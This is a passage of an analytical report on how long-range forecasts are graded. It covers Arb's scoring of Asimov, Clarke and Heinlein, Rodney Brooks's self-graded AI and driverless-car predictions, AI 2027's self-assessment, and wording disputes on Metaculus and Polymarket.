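These disagreements are not about the history of spaceflight. Choosing one grade over another changes Heinlein's overall score by less than two percentage points, but similar disagreements can arise over many entries on such a list. Wright was answering Justin Rye, who in 1997 had judged Heinlein's predictions laughably inaccurate. Dan Luu also read Rye's marks for the three writers and thought they were too generous.

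Arb changed some grades when readers objected. Heinlein had predicted that a giant radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft across a continent, and Arb first marked this as right. A reader, simon, complained and wanted it marked as a miss, but the data collector changed it to ambiguous. A miss would have lowered Karnofsky's percentage, which excludes ambiguous grades.

### Karnofsky against Luu

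Karnofsky concluded that the three writers had done about as well as you might expect from thoughtful people who hadn't worked very hard on their predictions. The writers gave no probabilities and little reasoning, whereas people who forecast transformative AI have surveyed hundreds of researchers, written reports that took thousands of hours and practised putting numbers on their uncertainty. Karnofsky argued that the AI forecasts should therefore be better than the writers', and that even a 50% hit rate on hard questions would be good enough to take them seriously.

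Luu looked at futurists from a Wikipedia list and found that those whose predictions were specific enough to score were right 3% to 10% of the time. Luu then criticised Karnofsky and Arb for "rounding up". The disagreement is partly about near misses. Luu drops ambiguous predictions, as Karnofsky does, but counts near misses as misses. Arb put ambiguous predictions and near misses in a single category, so nobody can apply Luu's rule exactly from the totals. Across the three writers, 171 predictions were right, 218 wrong and 69 in the middle. Leaving out all 69 gives a success rate of 44%, and counting them all as misses gives 37%, which is the largest difference the rule could make.

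Excluding vague claims that Arb had marked correct could lower the writers' score more. Luu found one passage about computers in professional sports that consisted entirely of questions, another saying that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full, and a third saying that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent with time. Luu would have refused to grade any of these, on the grounds that they were unfalsifiable or only continued a trend. But excluding such claims removes successes without adding failures, so Luu would have to exclude about 147 of the 171 correct predictions to lower the score from 44% to 10%.

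Luu also reads many of the remaining predictions more strictly than Arb did, especially when one sentence makes several claims. Clarke predicted that the descendants of factory robots would find better jobs by 2019, and listed some. Arb marked each job separately, with undersea explorers, heavy-construction workers, crime fighters and nuclear plant inspectors right and "cybernetic companions" wrong. Arb gave crime fighters a full mark partly because a police robot delivered a bomb in Dallas in 2016, but didn't consider Sony's robot dog enough to count for companions. Luu requires every claim joined by "and" to come true, and so marked Kurzweil wrong on a prediction that neural networks and genetic algorithms would both be in wide use. Under that rule, Clarke's whole sentence would be marked wrong because the companions were.

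The best evidence of how much leniency can matter is Luu's grading of Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine gradable predictions about computing in 2004. Luu found that 4.5 of the nine (50%) were right as written. When Luu gave credit for getting the direction right, as people often do for futurists, the score rose to between seven and eight (78% to 89%).

Still, the choice of forecasters explains much of the gap between Karnofsky and Luu. Luu didn't regrade Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein in full, and conceded that they would score significantly higher than the Wikipedia futurists even after a correction for near misses. The two also had different purposes, since Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range prediction is hopeless and Luu wanted to know whether anyone should rely on it. If a third of nonobvious predictions came true, that would show that long-range prediction isn't hopeless,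 but it would be a poor rate for anyone relying on it.

That argument depends on the word "nonobvious", and Arb's difficulty ratings are a weak measure of it. If they measured how unlikely a prediction had seemed, the difficult predictions should have failed much more often than the others. Heinlein's did, with only one of 17 right. But Clarke got 58% of his difficult predictions right and 45% of the others, and the three writers together got 40% and 45%. Part of the reason may be that the scale puts "oddly detailed" predictions in the same class as those that went beyond the trend.

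The raters also knew how things had turned out. Leech often smirked at an old claim, then realised it had come true under another name. A rater who knows the outcome can easily overrate a prediction because its wording sounds strange, or underrate it because what it describes is now ordinary. Karnofsky and Arb disagreed about Clarke's 1964 prediction that satellites would let people do business from Tahiti as well as from London. Arb lowered its difficulty score to 3, which removed it from the strictest set, but Karnofsky thought it more impressive than any of Clarke's predictions that remained there. Karnofsky had called it correct only by charitably reading "conduct business" as making a business call.

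Luu also complained that the effort behind recent AI forecasts doesn't make them reliable. In one of the reports Karnofsky relied on, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how fast computing got cheaper, and Luu thought the estimate of that rate had no good basis. A commenter, John Wentworth, guessed that the serious forecasts would do somewhat worse than the science fiction writers', because people who write official-looking reports are partly trying to look respectable.

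### Seven reasons to expect little from old forecasts

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's search for old forecasts, gave seven reasons why so little can be learned from them. This report has already discussed four, which are vague wording, missing evidence, missing probabilities and the lack of a baseline. The other three are that forecasters often had little reason to be accurate, because nobody planned to check; that studies are rarely designed to show why some forecasters did better than others; and that the old forecasts may be too different from the ones people need today.

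Arb's study handles missing evidence reasonably well. The graders attached links to many of their decisions, published the whole spreadsheet and offered $5 for every cell a reader got them to correct. One reader asked why Asimov had predicted in 1990 that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years. The data collector rechecked the book, found that the passage gave no date more precise than the year 3000, and moved the prediction to the list of those not yet due.

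The middle grade helped only a little with vague wording, and the data collector agreed that most of the entries were much too vague for even a clairvoyant to answer. The study has no probabilities, and it uses difficulty ratings in place of a baseline, whereas Muehlhauser wanted something like a poll of educated people taken when the forecast was made. The writers earned their living by being entertaining, and the data collector thought this had made their predictions worse. If so, their record understates how accurate people can be when they try.

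Three writers are also too few to explain why Asimov looked better than Heinlein. Luu attributes good forecasting to deep knowledge of the subject, but Luu's comparison can't settle the question either, because Luu chose the accurate forecasters from memory after finding none on the Wikipedia list. Karnofsky tried to make the old forecasts relevant by choosing writers who had predicted new technology, but one commenter replied that a machine able to do science much faster than people would be a far more dramatic change than anything in the examples.

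Most of these problems are easier to avoid before the forecasts are made. In studies that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began in the 1980s, experts answered political questions with a fixed set of answers that covered every possibility, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same, so Tetlock knew how well someone would do by guessing at random. Some forecasts were for 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the main results in 2005.

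### Professional forecasters

Muehlhauser also paid for a new retrospective study, which Mullins completed in 2018. Mullins registered the plan in advance, collected long-range forecasts from old documents and looked for data to check them against. When the data didn't cover exactly what was forecast, Mullins sometimes had to guess. One 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. It was unclear what counted as a city, and the two sources Mullins found had figures only for other years, so the number for 2000 had to be estimated from those figures. The study also compared the forecasts with a model of random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find the model convincing.

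A 2002 paper by Albright used a panel to deal with unclear forecasts. The panel graded 100 forecasts of technical innovations from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, eight experts from various scientific fields independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 ("Okay") or better.

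The scale had no option for a forecast that was too vague to judge. If four experts read one in a way that made it true and said "Okay", and four read it in a way that made it false and said "Oops", the average was 3 and the forecast failed. A single "Oops" was enough to fail a forecast unless two other panelists said "Bingo" to offset it. Albright's method therefore tended to count vagueness against the forecasters, while Karnofsky's left much of it out of the score.

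Even so, about 45% of the forecasts passed, almost exactly the science fiction writers' combined rate, which doesn't support Wentworth's guess that the professionals would do worse. The comparison is rough because the two sets of forecasts may have differed in difficulty. Karnofsky mentions two other retrospective studies, one of them on military technology, that found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, but he didn't think those numbers meant much without a sense of how hard the forecasts had been.

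Like Kurzweil, Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities, but Muehlhauser considered them grossly overconfident because their book seemed to present its forecasts as 90% to 95% likely. At 90% each, their average Brier score would have been about 0.45, far worse than always saying 50%. Karnofsky accepted that they sounded too sure but still thought getting almost half of such forecasts right was worth something.

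### Language models as graders

Arb's work was slow because collecting the texts took about five of its eight person-weeks, and people then had to find and grade hundreds of predictions. In January 2025 Jonny Spicer, of the forecasting organisation Sage, tried using language models to find and grade predictions. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a small trial on one newspaper article by Asimov. The trial used Arb's three grades but left out difficulty.

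Extracting the predictions was unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 in the same article, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before answering, was steadier and found between 12 and 17. In the run that Spicer thought representative, o1 listed 15 predictions to Arb's 14, and another model call matched ten of Arb's to counterparts in o1's list. Spicer suspected that o1 had left out two of the remaining four, about birth rates, because it was told to look for technology, and had merged the other two, about a space station and a return to the Moon, into other predictions about space.

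The model gave seven of the ten matched predictions the same grade as Arb did. With only ten cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Of the 14 predictions on Arb's full list, the model found and identically graded seven. Spicer had adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's generally harsher grades closer to Arb's, so the result partly reflects that tuning. The model might also have seen some of Arb's grades in training, since Arb published them in 2022.

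Spicer expected that giving the model more examples would raise the share of identical grades to about 90%, but was less sure that it could handle texts that only imply their predictions, as much of Clarke's 1986 book does. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, Spicer (2025) asked readers what would make them trust such results. One wanted to be able to look up the exact wording of every statement, or at least of a large random sample. Another would not cite the results to a policymaker if the people graded had been cherry-picked.

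A stronger test would use texts that were not used to write the instructions, and several people would grade them without seeing each other's marks or the model's. How much the graders disagreed would show how much agreement to expect from the model. A single set of human grades is a poor target when it includes mistakes. Arb's first version wrongly marked Heinlein right about the radar net, and a model that matched it perfectly would have made the same mistake.

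## Forecasters who publish their own scorecards

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were dead by the time Arb graded their predictions, so nobody could ask them what they had meant. Living forecasters can explain what they meant, and some publish their own grades. Kurzweil did so after critics had started criticizing his record, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks committed to grading himself on the day he made his predictions.

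Brooks co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot and used to direct MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. On 1 January 2018 he posted a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, because he thought people expected all three far too soon. He promised to review the list every New Year's Day until 2050.

### Dates and definitions

Brooks uses three kinds of date:

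- NET 2028 ("no earlier than") means that the event will not happen before 2028.
- BY 2031 means that it will happen by 2031.
- NIML ("not in my lifetime") means that it will not happen before 2050.

Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together make a window. In his first review, Brooks (2019) coloured accurate predictions green, those that were too pessimistic red and those that were too optimistic blue. He leaves the 2018 post unchanged and writes dated comments next to a copy of each prediction.

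A NET prediction can fail only if the event happens early, so it is still right if the event never happens. Only one of the 18 entries on cars includes a BY date, so Brooks would score very well on them if the whole industry gave up. He is aware of this, and colours some NET predictions pale blue when the date has passed and the event still looks remote. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-year update, Brooks (2026) remarks that his dates for people on Mars now look wildly optimistic to him but will still count as "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. He gives no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for him either.

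Brooks expected arguments about definitions and tried to define his terms in advance. He had recently tweeted that people reached the Moon without machine learning. Someone replied that the Apollo missions used Kalman filtering, a statistical method for tracking a spacecraft from noisy measurements, and that this was machine learning. Brooks predicted that people would similarly claim that things on his list had already happened.

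Defining terms in advance worked well for Brooks's flying car prediction. His 2018 post requires a vehicle that can drive anywhere a car can. Someone in office clothes, with a few hours of training and no pilot's licence, must also be able to take it 100 miles, much of that in the air, without filing a plan. Companies later began to use "flying car" for electric helicopters with many rotors, which can't drive on roads, but Brooks could rule these out by pointing to his 2018 definition.

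### The January 2026 scorecard

Eight years after making his predictions, Brooks (2026) concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that they had "held up pretty well" but had been a little too optimistic overall. People had called him a pessimist for predicting that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, but the share was under 8.5% in the first three quarters of 2025. He had also predicted that a laboratory robot able to carry a parcel from a van into a house would appear no earlier than 2025, and found that nobody had demonstrated anything close.

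He graded himself strictly in at least one case. He had predicted that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into repetitive patterns. He marked this too optimistic because language models still lacked a proper memory of past events. A lenient grader could have marked it correct, because ChatGPT had been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since April 2025.

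Brooks also admits in his scorecard that he had not foreseen how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he wrote his list and 582 times eight years later. His grades don't reflect this miss because he had made no prediction about launch frequency.

### What counts as a driverless taxi

Brooks predicted in 2018 that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. By the end of 2024, Waymo was selling rides across much of San Francisco in cars with nobody at the wheel. Brooks (2025) conceded that the service "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but did not mark himself wrong. Waymo has remote staff who help the cars when they get stuck. He created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for cases like this, where something seems to have happened but in his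 view was not what the companies had promised.

The grade depends on what "driverless" and "arbitrary" mean:

| Reading | Did Waymo's service in San Francisco meet it by the end of 2024? | Grade for "not before 2032" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody in the car is driving | Yes | Wrong |
| Nobody is driving, in the car or remotely | Yes, if giving advice is not driving | Wrong |
| No person helps the car during the ride | No | Still open |
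| The passenger can choose the exact spot | No | Still open |

The 2018 post doesn't mention remote operators. Brooks first ruled them out in January 2019, when he wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". That was before Waymo ran a taxi service with empty driver's seats, so he did not invent the condition to avoid a bad grade. But people can reasonably disagree about whether Waymo's remote staff are "operating" the cars. By Brooks's account, they don't steer or brake, but give advice, such as telling a car to move into the next lane and go round a parked truck.

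Many graders would also consider how much help the cars need. Brooks cites reports that people intervened every mile or two, and in 2026 he put the rate at once every few miles, but the companies don't advertise the figure.

His best argument is that driverless taxis were supposed to be cheap because they needed no staff, and remote helpers reduce that advantage. Relying on remote helpers can also cause delays. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for staff to confirm what to do at some of the traffic lights that had gone dark. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

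Brooks wrote in his 2018 post that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" and that the real test was whether the owners of driverless taxis were making money. Had he graded on profit, he would have been applying a condition that readers had seen from the start, but he has based his grades mostly on the use of remote staff.

Some of his other rulings are harder to defend. His prediction about the first driverless taxi service in a major US city explicitly allowed "restrictions on weather and time of day". When Waymo began carrying passengers without a driver in Chandler, Arizona, Brooks (2020) gave several reasons for not counting it. He fairly objected that Chandler is a suburb of Phoenix and only the 84th largest city in the country, but he also complained that the taxis did not run in the rain, which his wording permitted.

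In mid-2026 he graded a third prediction correct, 18 months early. It said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. For this entry he relaxed his definition of driverless to include services with remote helpers. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach 50, and his early grade is probably safe. But he did not use the relaxed definition for the 2032 entry, where it would have removed his main reason for not marking himself wrong.

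### The next big thing in AI

Brooks also predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) looked at the candidates, including transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and found that all of them derived from deep learning. He wrote that he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade" if nothing else turned up.

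Two years later he decided that large language models were the next big thing and counted the prediction as correct. These models run on transformers, and in his 2026 scorecard he describes them as built on top of deep networks. By the standard he had set in 2022, the prediction was a miss, or at best undecided until the end of 2027.

The later grade is defensible because it fits Brooks's stated intent. He had told the AI researcher Yann LeCun in 2018 that he didn't expect deep learning to go away, only that the excitement would move to a new "poster child", and ChatGPT certainly became one. But his stated criterion supports a different grade. He chose the favourable one, and his 2026 scorecard doesn't mention the warning from 2022.

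### Grading a scenario

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had to grade its own forecast, *AI 2027*, which is written as a story. Published in April 2025, it describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates AI research and builds superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The text and its footnotes include both numbers, such as the scores AI agents would reach on particular benchmarks, and descriptions of what the agents would be like to use.

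In early 2026 the group published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which treats the two kinds of claim separately. For the numerical predictions, the group estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 100% means progress was as fast as predicted and 50% means it was half as fast. The overall estimate was very roughly 65%.

*AI 2027* forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, by mid-2025. OpenAI's Operator had scored 38% in January, and Anthropic reported 66% for Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, ten months after Operator's release. Under a yes-or-no rule, the forecast failed whether "mid-2025" means the end of June or the end of August. But the choice of date changes the estimated pace of progress. If the deadline was the end of June, the forecast allowed a little over five months for a gain that took ten, so progress ran at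 about 52% of the predicted pace. If it was the end of August, the figure is about 72%.

Reporting the pace of events tells readers more than marking a prediction as missed, because it distinguishes a forecast that was a few months early from one that was years early. It also suggests how to correct the forecast. The scenario covers about 32 months, from publication to the end of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same events would take about 49 months and end in spring 2029, if the pace stayed constant. But a pace has no built-in threshold for being wrong, so readers have to decide for themselves what pace counts as a failure.

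The group judged most of the qualitative predictions, which are much easier to satisfy, to be on pace. For mid-2025, the scenario describes agents that companies advertise as personal assistants but that are unreliable and struggle to find wide use. Few people would dispute that this happened, but the scenario sets no threshold for reliability, so it is hard to say how reliable the agents would have had to be for the description to be wrong. Still, the group published a headline number that counted against its scenario, which is some evidence that it graded in good faith.

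### "90 percent of the code"

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a shorter-term forecast that has caused more argument. At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months". That puts the deadline between 10 June and 10 September 2025, but he did not say whose code he meant.

If the forecast meant all code written by anyone, it failed. Google, which builds its own AI coding tools, told investors in October 2025 that AI was generating nearly half of its code. The worldwide share, which includes companies that had barely tried such tools, can hardly have been 90% a month earlier. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists the forecast as missed.

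If the prediction means the code at Anthropic, it may have come true. In October 2025 Amodei acknowledged that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but said it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at several companies it works with. That was a month after the deadline, and his statement doesn't establish when the share passed 90%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the claim that month. He thought that the forecast had failed on a straightforward reading, and that the figure for Anthropic depended on what one counted.

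Measuring how much code AI writes is hard even inside one company. Suppose a finished product has 1,000 lines of code, 600 of them written by AI, and AI also wrote 3,000 lines of temporary scripts. AI then wrote 60% of the product's code and 90% of all the code. Someone also has to decide whether a line that a model drafted and an engineer corrected counts as written by AI.

Listeners in March probably did not think Amodei was talking only about Anthropic, since the question was about AI's effect on jobs. "All code" is therefore the better reading, and on that reading the forecast was wrong. One published sentence defining "the code" would have prevented most of this dispute. Amodei also has an interest in the answer, because Anthropic sells the models that write the code. Outsiders depend on the company for the figures.

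### The author as grader

Forecasters know what they meant to predict, but outside graders can misread it. AI Forecast Ledger marks as missed a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Hinton added that people should stop training radiologists. The site would have counted the prediction as correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and it cites 17.3% growth in their number in the United States between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against Hinton's advice, but it doesn't test whether software could read scans better than people. Two AI models gave the same verdict in what the site calls a blind check, but this doesn't support the verdict if the site's rule tested a different claim from Hinton's.

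Forecasters can also explain why a prediction failed, which is often more useful than the grade. Brooks worked out that he had been right about special freeway lanes for driverless cars only because nobody had tried to build them, and asked whether he deserved any credit. An outsider with a checklist would have marked the prediction correct. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) also admitted that frustration with venture capitalists had made him too pessimistic about how soon they would see through the hype.

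The objection to self-grading is that the author wants a good result and gets to decide every close call. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts sixteen of seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. That may be fair, but his first prediction for 2026 was that AGI would not arrive, and a forecaster who predicts this benefits from a strict definition of AGI, just as an AI company benefits from a loose one. Self-grading can also hurt the author. Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, an essay prompted by rereading WIRED magazine's archive, argues that people who reinterpret their old predictions until they come out right never learn from them.

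Publishing the list and the criteria early removes some of the temptation, because readers can notice if Brooks drops his failures or changes a date. His date for the first driverless taxi service did change, from NET 2022 in his posts up to January 2021 to NET 2021 from January 2022 onwards. This looks like a copying error and doesn't affect the grade he gave, but anyone can find it because the original is still online.

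Criteria written in advance don't help with developments the author failed to imagine, such as a taxi with an empty driver's seat and a helper in an office. Someone has to extend the definition afterward, and although the author knows best what it was meant to cover, he is a poor choice to judge the result. Brooks could reduce the problem by letting someone else rule on the "hemming and hawing" cases after hearing his explanation, or by publishing the grade under each reading. For the 2032 entry, readers would see that he was wrong about when people could hail a car with no driver in it, and that it is still an open question when such a car can manage without human help.

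## Forecasting-platform questions whose wording missed their purpose

Brooks could extend his definition of "driverless" afterwards without affecting anyone else's score. On a forecasting platform, many people have relied on one reading of a question, and a ruling that adopts another reading lowers their scores or loses them money. Platforms therefore try to keep to the criteria they published. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, distinguishes ambiguous questions, where people can't tell how the question should resolve, from misaligned ones, where the wording may be perfectly clear but misses the question writer's intent.

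### A stabbing and a dashboard

The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. One question was whether there would be a violent confrontation between China and a neighbour in the South China Sea. To make "violent confrontation" checkable, the criteria required a death in a clash between different countries. The question was meant to be about military confrontations, but it resolved yes because a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer.

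Mellers took this as a sign of how hard life is to predict. David Manheim, a researcher who has written about how to resolve forecasts, blamed the question, because its purpose was to predict Chinese aggression. A forecaster who read the criteria carefully could have allowed for deaths among fishermen and coast guards, but the forecast would then have been less useful. For example, a forecaster who gave a military clash a 5% chance and some other deadly incident 15% would have done best to report about 20%. Anyone worried about a war would then have thought the forecaster considered a clash four times as likely as he or she did.

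Good Judgment later ran a COVID-19 dashboard with Open Philanthropy. It had questions on how many cases and deaths would be "reported/estimated as of 31 March 2021", based on Johns Hopkins University reporting and estimates. The wording seemed clear until it emerged that testing was so limited that reported totals would fall far short of estimated ones. Forecasters then spent part of their discussion on which figure would count.

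Suppose a forecaster knew that the reported total would be 30 million and the estimate 90 million, and thought the graders were 80% likely to use the reported total. The best forecast would put 80% on the range containing 30 million and 20% on the range containing 90 million. A reader would see great uncertainty about the epidemic, although the forecaster had none. One could infer from the word order that the reported number took priority, but Manheim cites this as an example of tortuous interpretation, which he calls unhelpful.

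### Fifty seats

Metaculus is a forecasting platform where people submit probabilities and earn points instead of placing bets. One of its questions, written for a contest, asked about a "Democratic majority in the US senate" after the 2020 election. The criteria required Democrats to hold at least 51 seats. The Senate split 50-50, and the vice president's tie-breaking vote gave Democrats control, which people informally called a majority.

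Metaculus's administrators applied the number literally and resolved the question no, because the vice president votes but doesn't hold a seat. The contest's organisers had promised to consult at least three independent people about disputed cases, and the resolution stayed the same.

The ruling is easy to defend, but anyone who had used the forecast to plan for a Democratic Senate would have been misled. The criteria also didn't specify whether "Democrats" included independents who sat with the party, as two of the fifty senators did. This didn't affect the ruling, but with one more seat, the graders would have had to decide.

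### Zelensky's suit

Polymarket is a betting site where people use cryptocurrency to trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a share price of 20 cents means roughly a 20% chance. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wore military-style clothes throughout the war with Russia, and when a reporter asked him why, he said he would wear a suit once the war was over. PolymarketGuide's *Market Overview* describes betting that he would wear a suit as "essentially a leveraged bet on peace". It adds that the Ukrainian word he used for "suit" can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit.

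According to Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, the market would resolve yes if someone photographed or filmed Zelensky "wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June 2025. The resolution source was "a consensus of credible reporting", and the rules didn't define "suit" or mention peace. At a NATO summit in late June, Zelensky wore a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt, as 404 Media reported. The BBC, the New York Post and others called the outfit a suit, according to cryptonewz (2025).

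Polymarket leaves contested rulings to a separate system called UMA. According to NexusFi's account of the procedure, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, usually $750. Anyone can dispute the proposal within two hours by posting an equal bond. The first dispute restarts the process. If someone disputes the new proposal too, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token vote on the outcome, with votes weighted by the number of tokens they have staked.

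The suit market went through three disputed proposals, according to PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution and Response*. In the first two, about 93% and 94% of the voting power backed "no suit yet". In the third, in July, 93% backed "no suit", and the market resolved to "no" on 8 July. Its trading volume had reached $242 million, but volume counts a share each time it changes hands, so less money than that depended on the ruling.

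The prominent bettor RememberAmalek objected that UMA penalises people who vote against the majority, so voters try to guess how the majority will vote. A token holder who thought the outfit was a suit but expected others to vote no would then have had a reason to vote no too. The 93% is therefore weak evidence of what the voters believed. Traders were predicting how the voters would vote, and "yes" shares never rose above 20 cents in the final window, regardless of how newspapers described the jacket.

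Other critics suspected that large holders had fixed the result. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the top ten voters held about 30% of the tokens in an average vote. Even if they held that share here and all voted no, about 90% of the remaining tokens also went to no. The ten could not have decided the outcome alone, though smaller holders may have followed them.

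UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion, and that token holders had a strong incentive to be honest because a manipulated system would make their tokens worthless. That argument is weaker for anyone whose bet is worth more than their tokens. All UMA tokens together were worth $95 million, much less than the market's volume, but each voter's incentive depended on how much their own tokens and bets were worth.

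There was a good case for resolving the market yes under its wording, because the criterion was what credible outlets reported, but as a bet on peace it should have resolved no, since the war was still going on. The voters' answer fits the market's purpose better than its text, although they may just have thought the outfit was not a suit. Neither Polymarket nor UMA had refunded a disputed market before, according to PolymarketGuide's *Polymarket's Response*. UMA later restricted outcome proposals to an approved list of parties, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. This should reduce premature proposals, but it leaves the meaning of "suit" undefined.

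### A permanent peace

In June 2026 the same system ruled on the word "permanent" in a set of Polymarket markets on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a permanent peace deal by various dates. Under the rules, reproduced in Papermarket's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?*, an agreement counted if it explicitly indicated that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease". Explicitly temporary agreements did not count.

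In mid-June the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding. It included a 60-day ceasefire and left Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions for later talks, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Supporters of "yes" cited Pakistan's prime minister, who had described the deal as an immediate and permanent end to military operations, according to 杨's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*. Opponents cited President Trump, who said two days after the 15 June deadline that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

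More than 99% of the voting power backed yes while the vote was still open, and the market resolved to yes. By then people had staked almost $480 million on the whole set, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026). One losing trader calculated that seven of the 565 voters held more than half the votes, and a group of losing bettors planned to go to court. At least three wallets had both bet on yes and voted for it, which UMA allows. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found such overlaps common.

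The majority was so large that yes would have won without the seven biggest holders, assuming their absence didn't change how the others voted. The text also gave some support to the result. A war can "have ended" in June and begin again in August, so the criteria were easier to meet than the word "permanent" in the title suggested. Trading stayed open during the dispute, so people could bet on how the token holders would vote.

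### What the remedies do to forecasts

Manheim discusses five ways of dealing with questions like these, apart from calling in experts. An example makes their effects easier to compare. Suppose the question is whether household robots will be in common use by 2035. A forecaster expects a clear yes with probability 10%, a clear no with probability 60%, and a borderline result with probability 30%. The question's author would call two thirds of the borderline results a yes, so the probability the author wants to learn is 30% (10% + 20%).

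| How the platform treats borderline results | The forecaster's best report |
| --- | --- |
| Inflexible wording makes them all no | 10% |
| Detailed criteria settle half of them as the author would, and the rest default to no | 20% |
| It annuls the question | 14% |
| Traders can buy "invalid" | Yes 10 cents, no 60 cents, invalid 30 cents |
| It resolves them at 50% | 25% |

Inflexible criteria would have resolved the COVID-19 question using the last number on the Johns Hopkins dashboard, even if the dashboard closed early. Forecasters would have known which figure counted, but they would also have had to predict what would happen to the dashboard. Strict wording rewards forecasters for studying the details of the criteria, including those unrelated to the subject.

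A question's author can instead try to specify how to resolve every case. For example, if the dashboard gives a range, graders use the highest figure. If the dashboard closes, they ask the people who ran it for a final number, and if nobody answers, they project the last month's trend. Forecasters then have to estimate how likely each case is. The author also needs a simple fallback rule for unforeseen cases, so some inflexibility remains.

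A platform can also annul the question. Since April 2023, Metaculus has annulled questions only when the facts are clear but the question is not, and it marks a question ambiguous when the facts themselves are unclear. Gil points out that the risk of annulment discourages people from taking part, because they may do the research for nothing.

It also changes the forecasts of people who do take part. They receive a score only if the question resolves, so their best report is the probability of yes given that it resolves. In the example, that is 10 / (10 + 60), or 14%, less than half the probability the author wants to know. Metaculus warns against questions that can realistically end only in yes or in annulment. The best report on such a question is 100%, however unlikely the event.

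Augur, another prediction market, lets people buy a contract that pays out if the question turns out to be invalid. Traders can use it as insurance, and everyone else can take a high price as a sign that the wording is bad. In the example, a reader would see a 30% chance that the question is invalid, which the 14% forecast doesn't show. The contract also pays people for finding flaws, but it can pay them for creating flaws too. Gil notes that scammers profited from deliberately invalid questions on an early version of Augur. Manheim objects that some invalid questions have an answer that most people would consider right, and the contract doesn't reward those who predicted it.

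Resolving a question to a probability gives partial credit. In Manheim's example, a baseball game is rained out with one team three runs ahead in the seventh inning. The market could resolve at the share of past games that teams in that position won. If a question resolves at *r*, the Brier score becomes *r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*², and the best forecast is the expected value of *r*. Forecasters are still rewarded for research, but they need to know how the graders will choose *r*.

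One reader suggested paying everyone the last market price instead, since anyone with a better estimate would not need the market. Manheim replied that if trading stopped before the game, anyone who had watched seven innings would know more than the final price reflected. Estimates for baseball can be calculated from thousands of past games, but there is no similar record for deciding to what degree Zelensky's outfit counted as a suit.

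Another reader proposed publishing many versions of a question with slightly different wording and grading each one literally. Traders who noticed the differences would profit, and the prices would show how much the wording mattered. Manheim objected to the cost of keeping so many forecasts up to date. He estimated that two dozen people spending half an hour each on a single question would cost thousands of dollars a week. That seems high for twelve hours of work, but the cost would grow with each extra version.

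### Rules and principles

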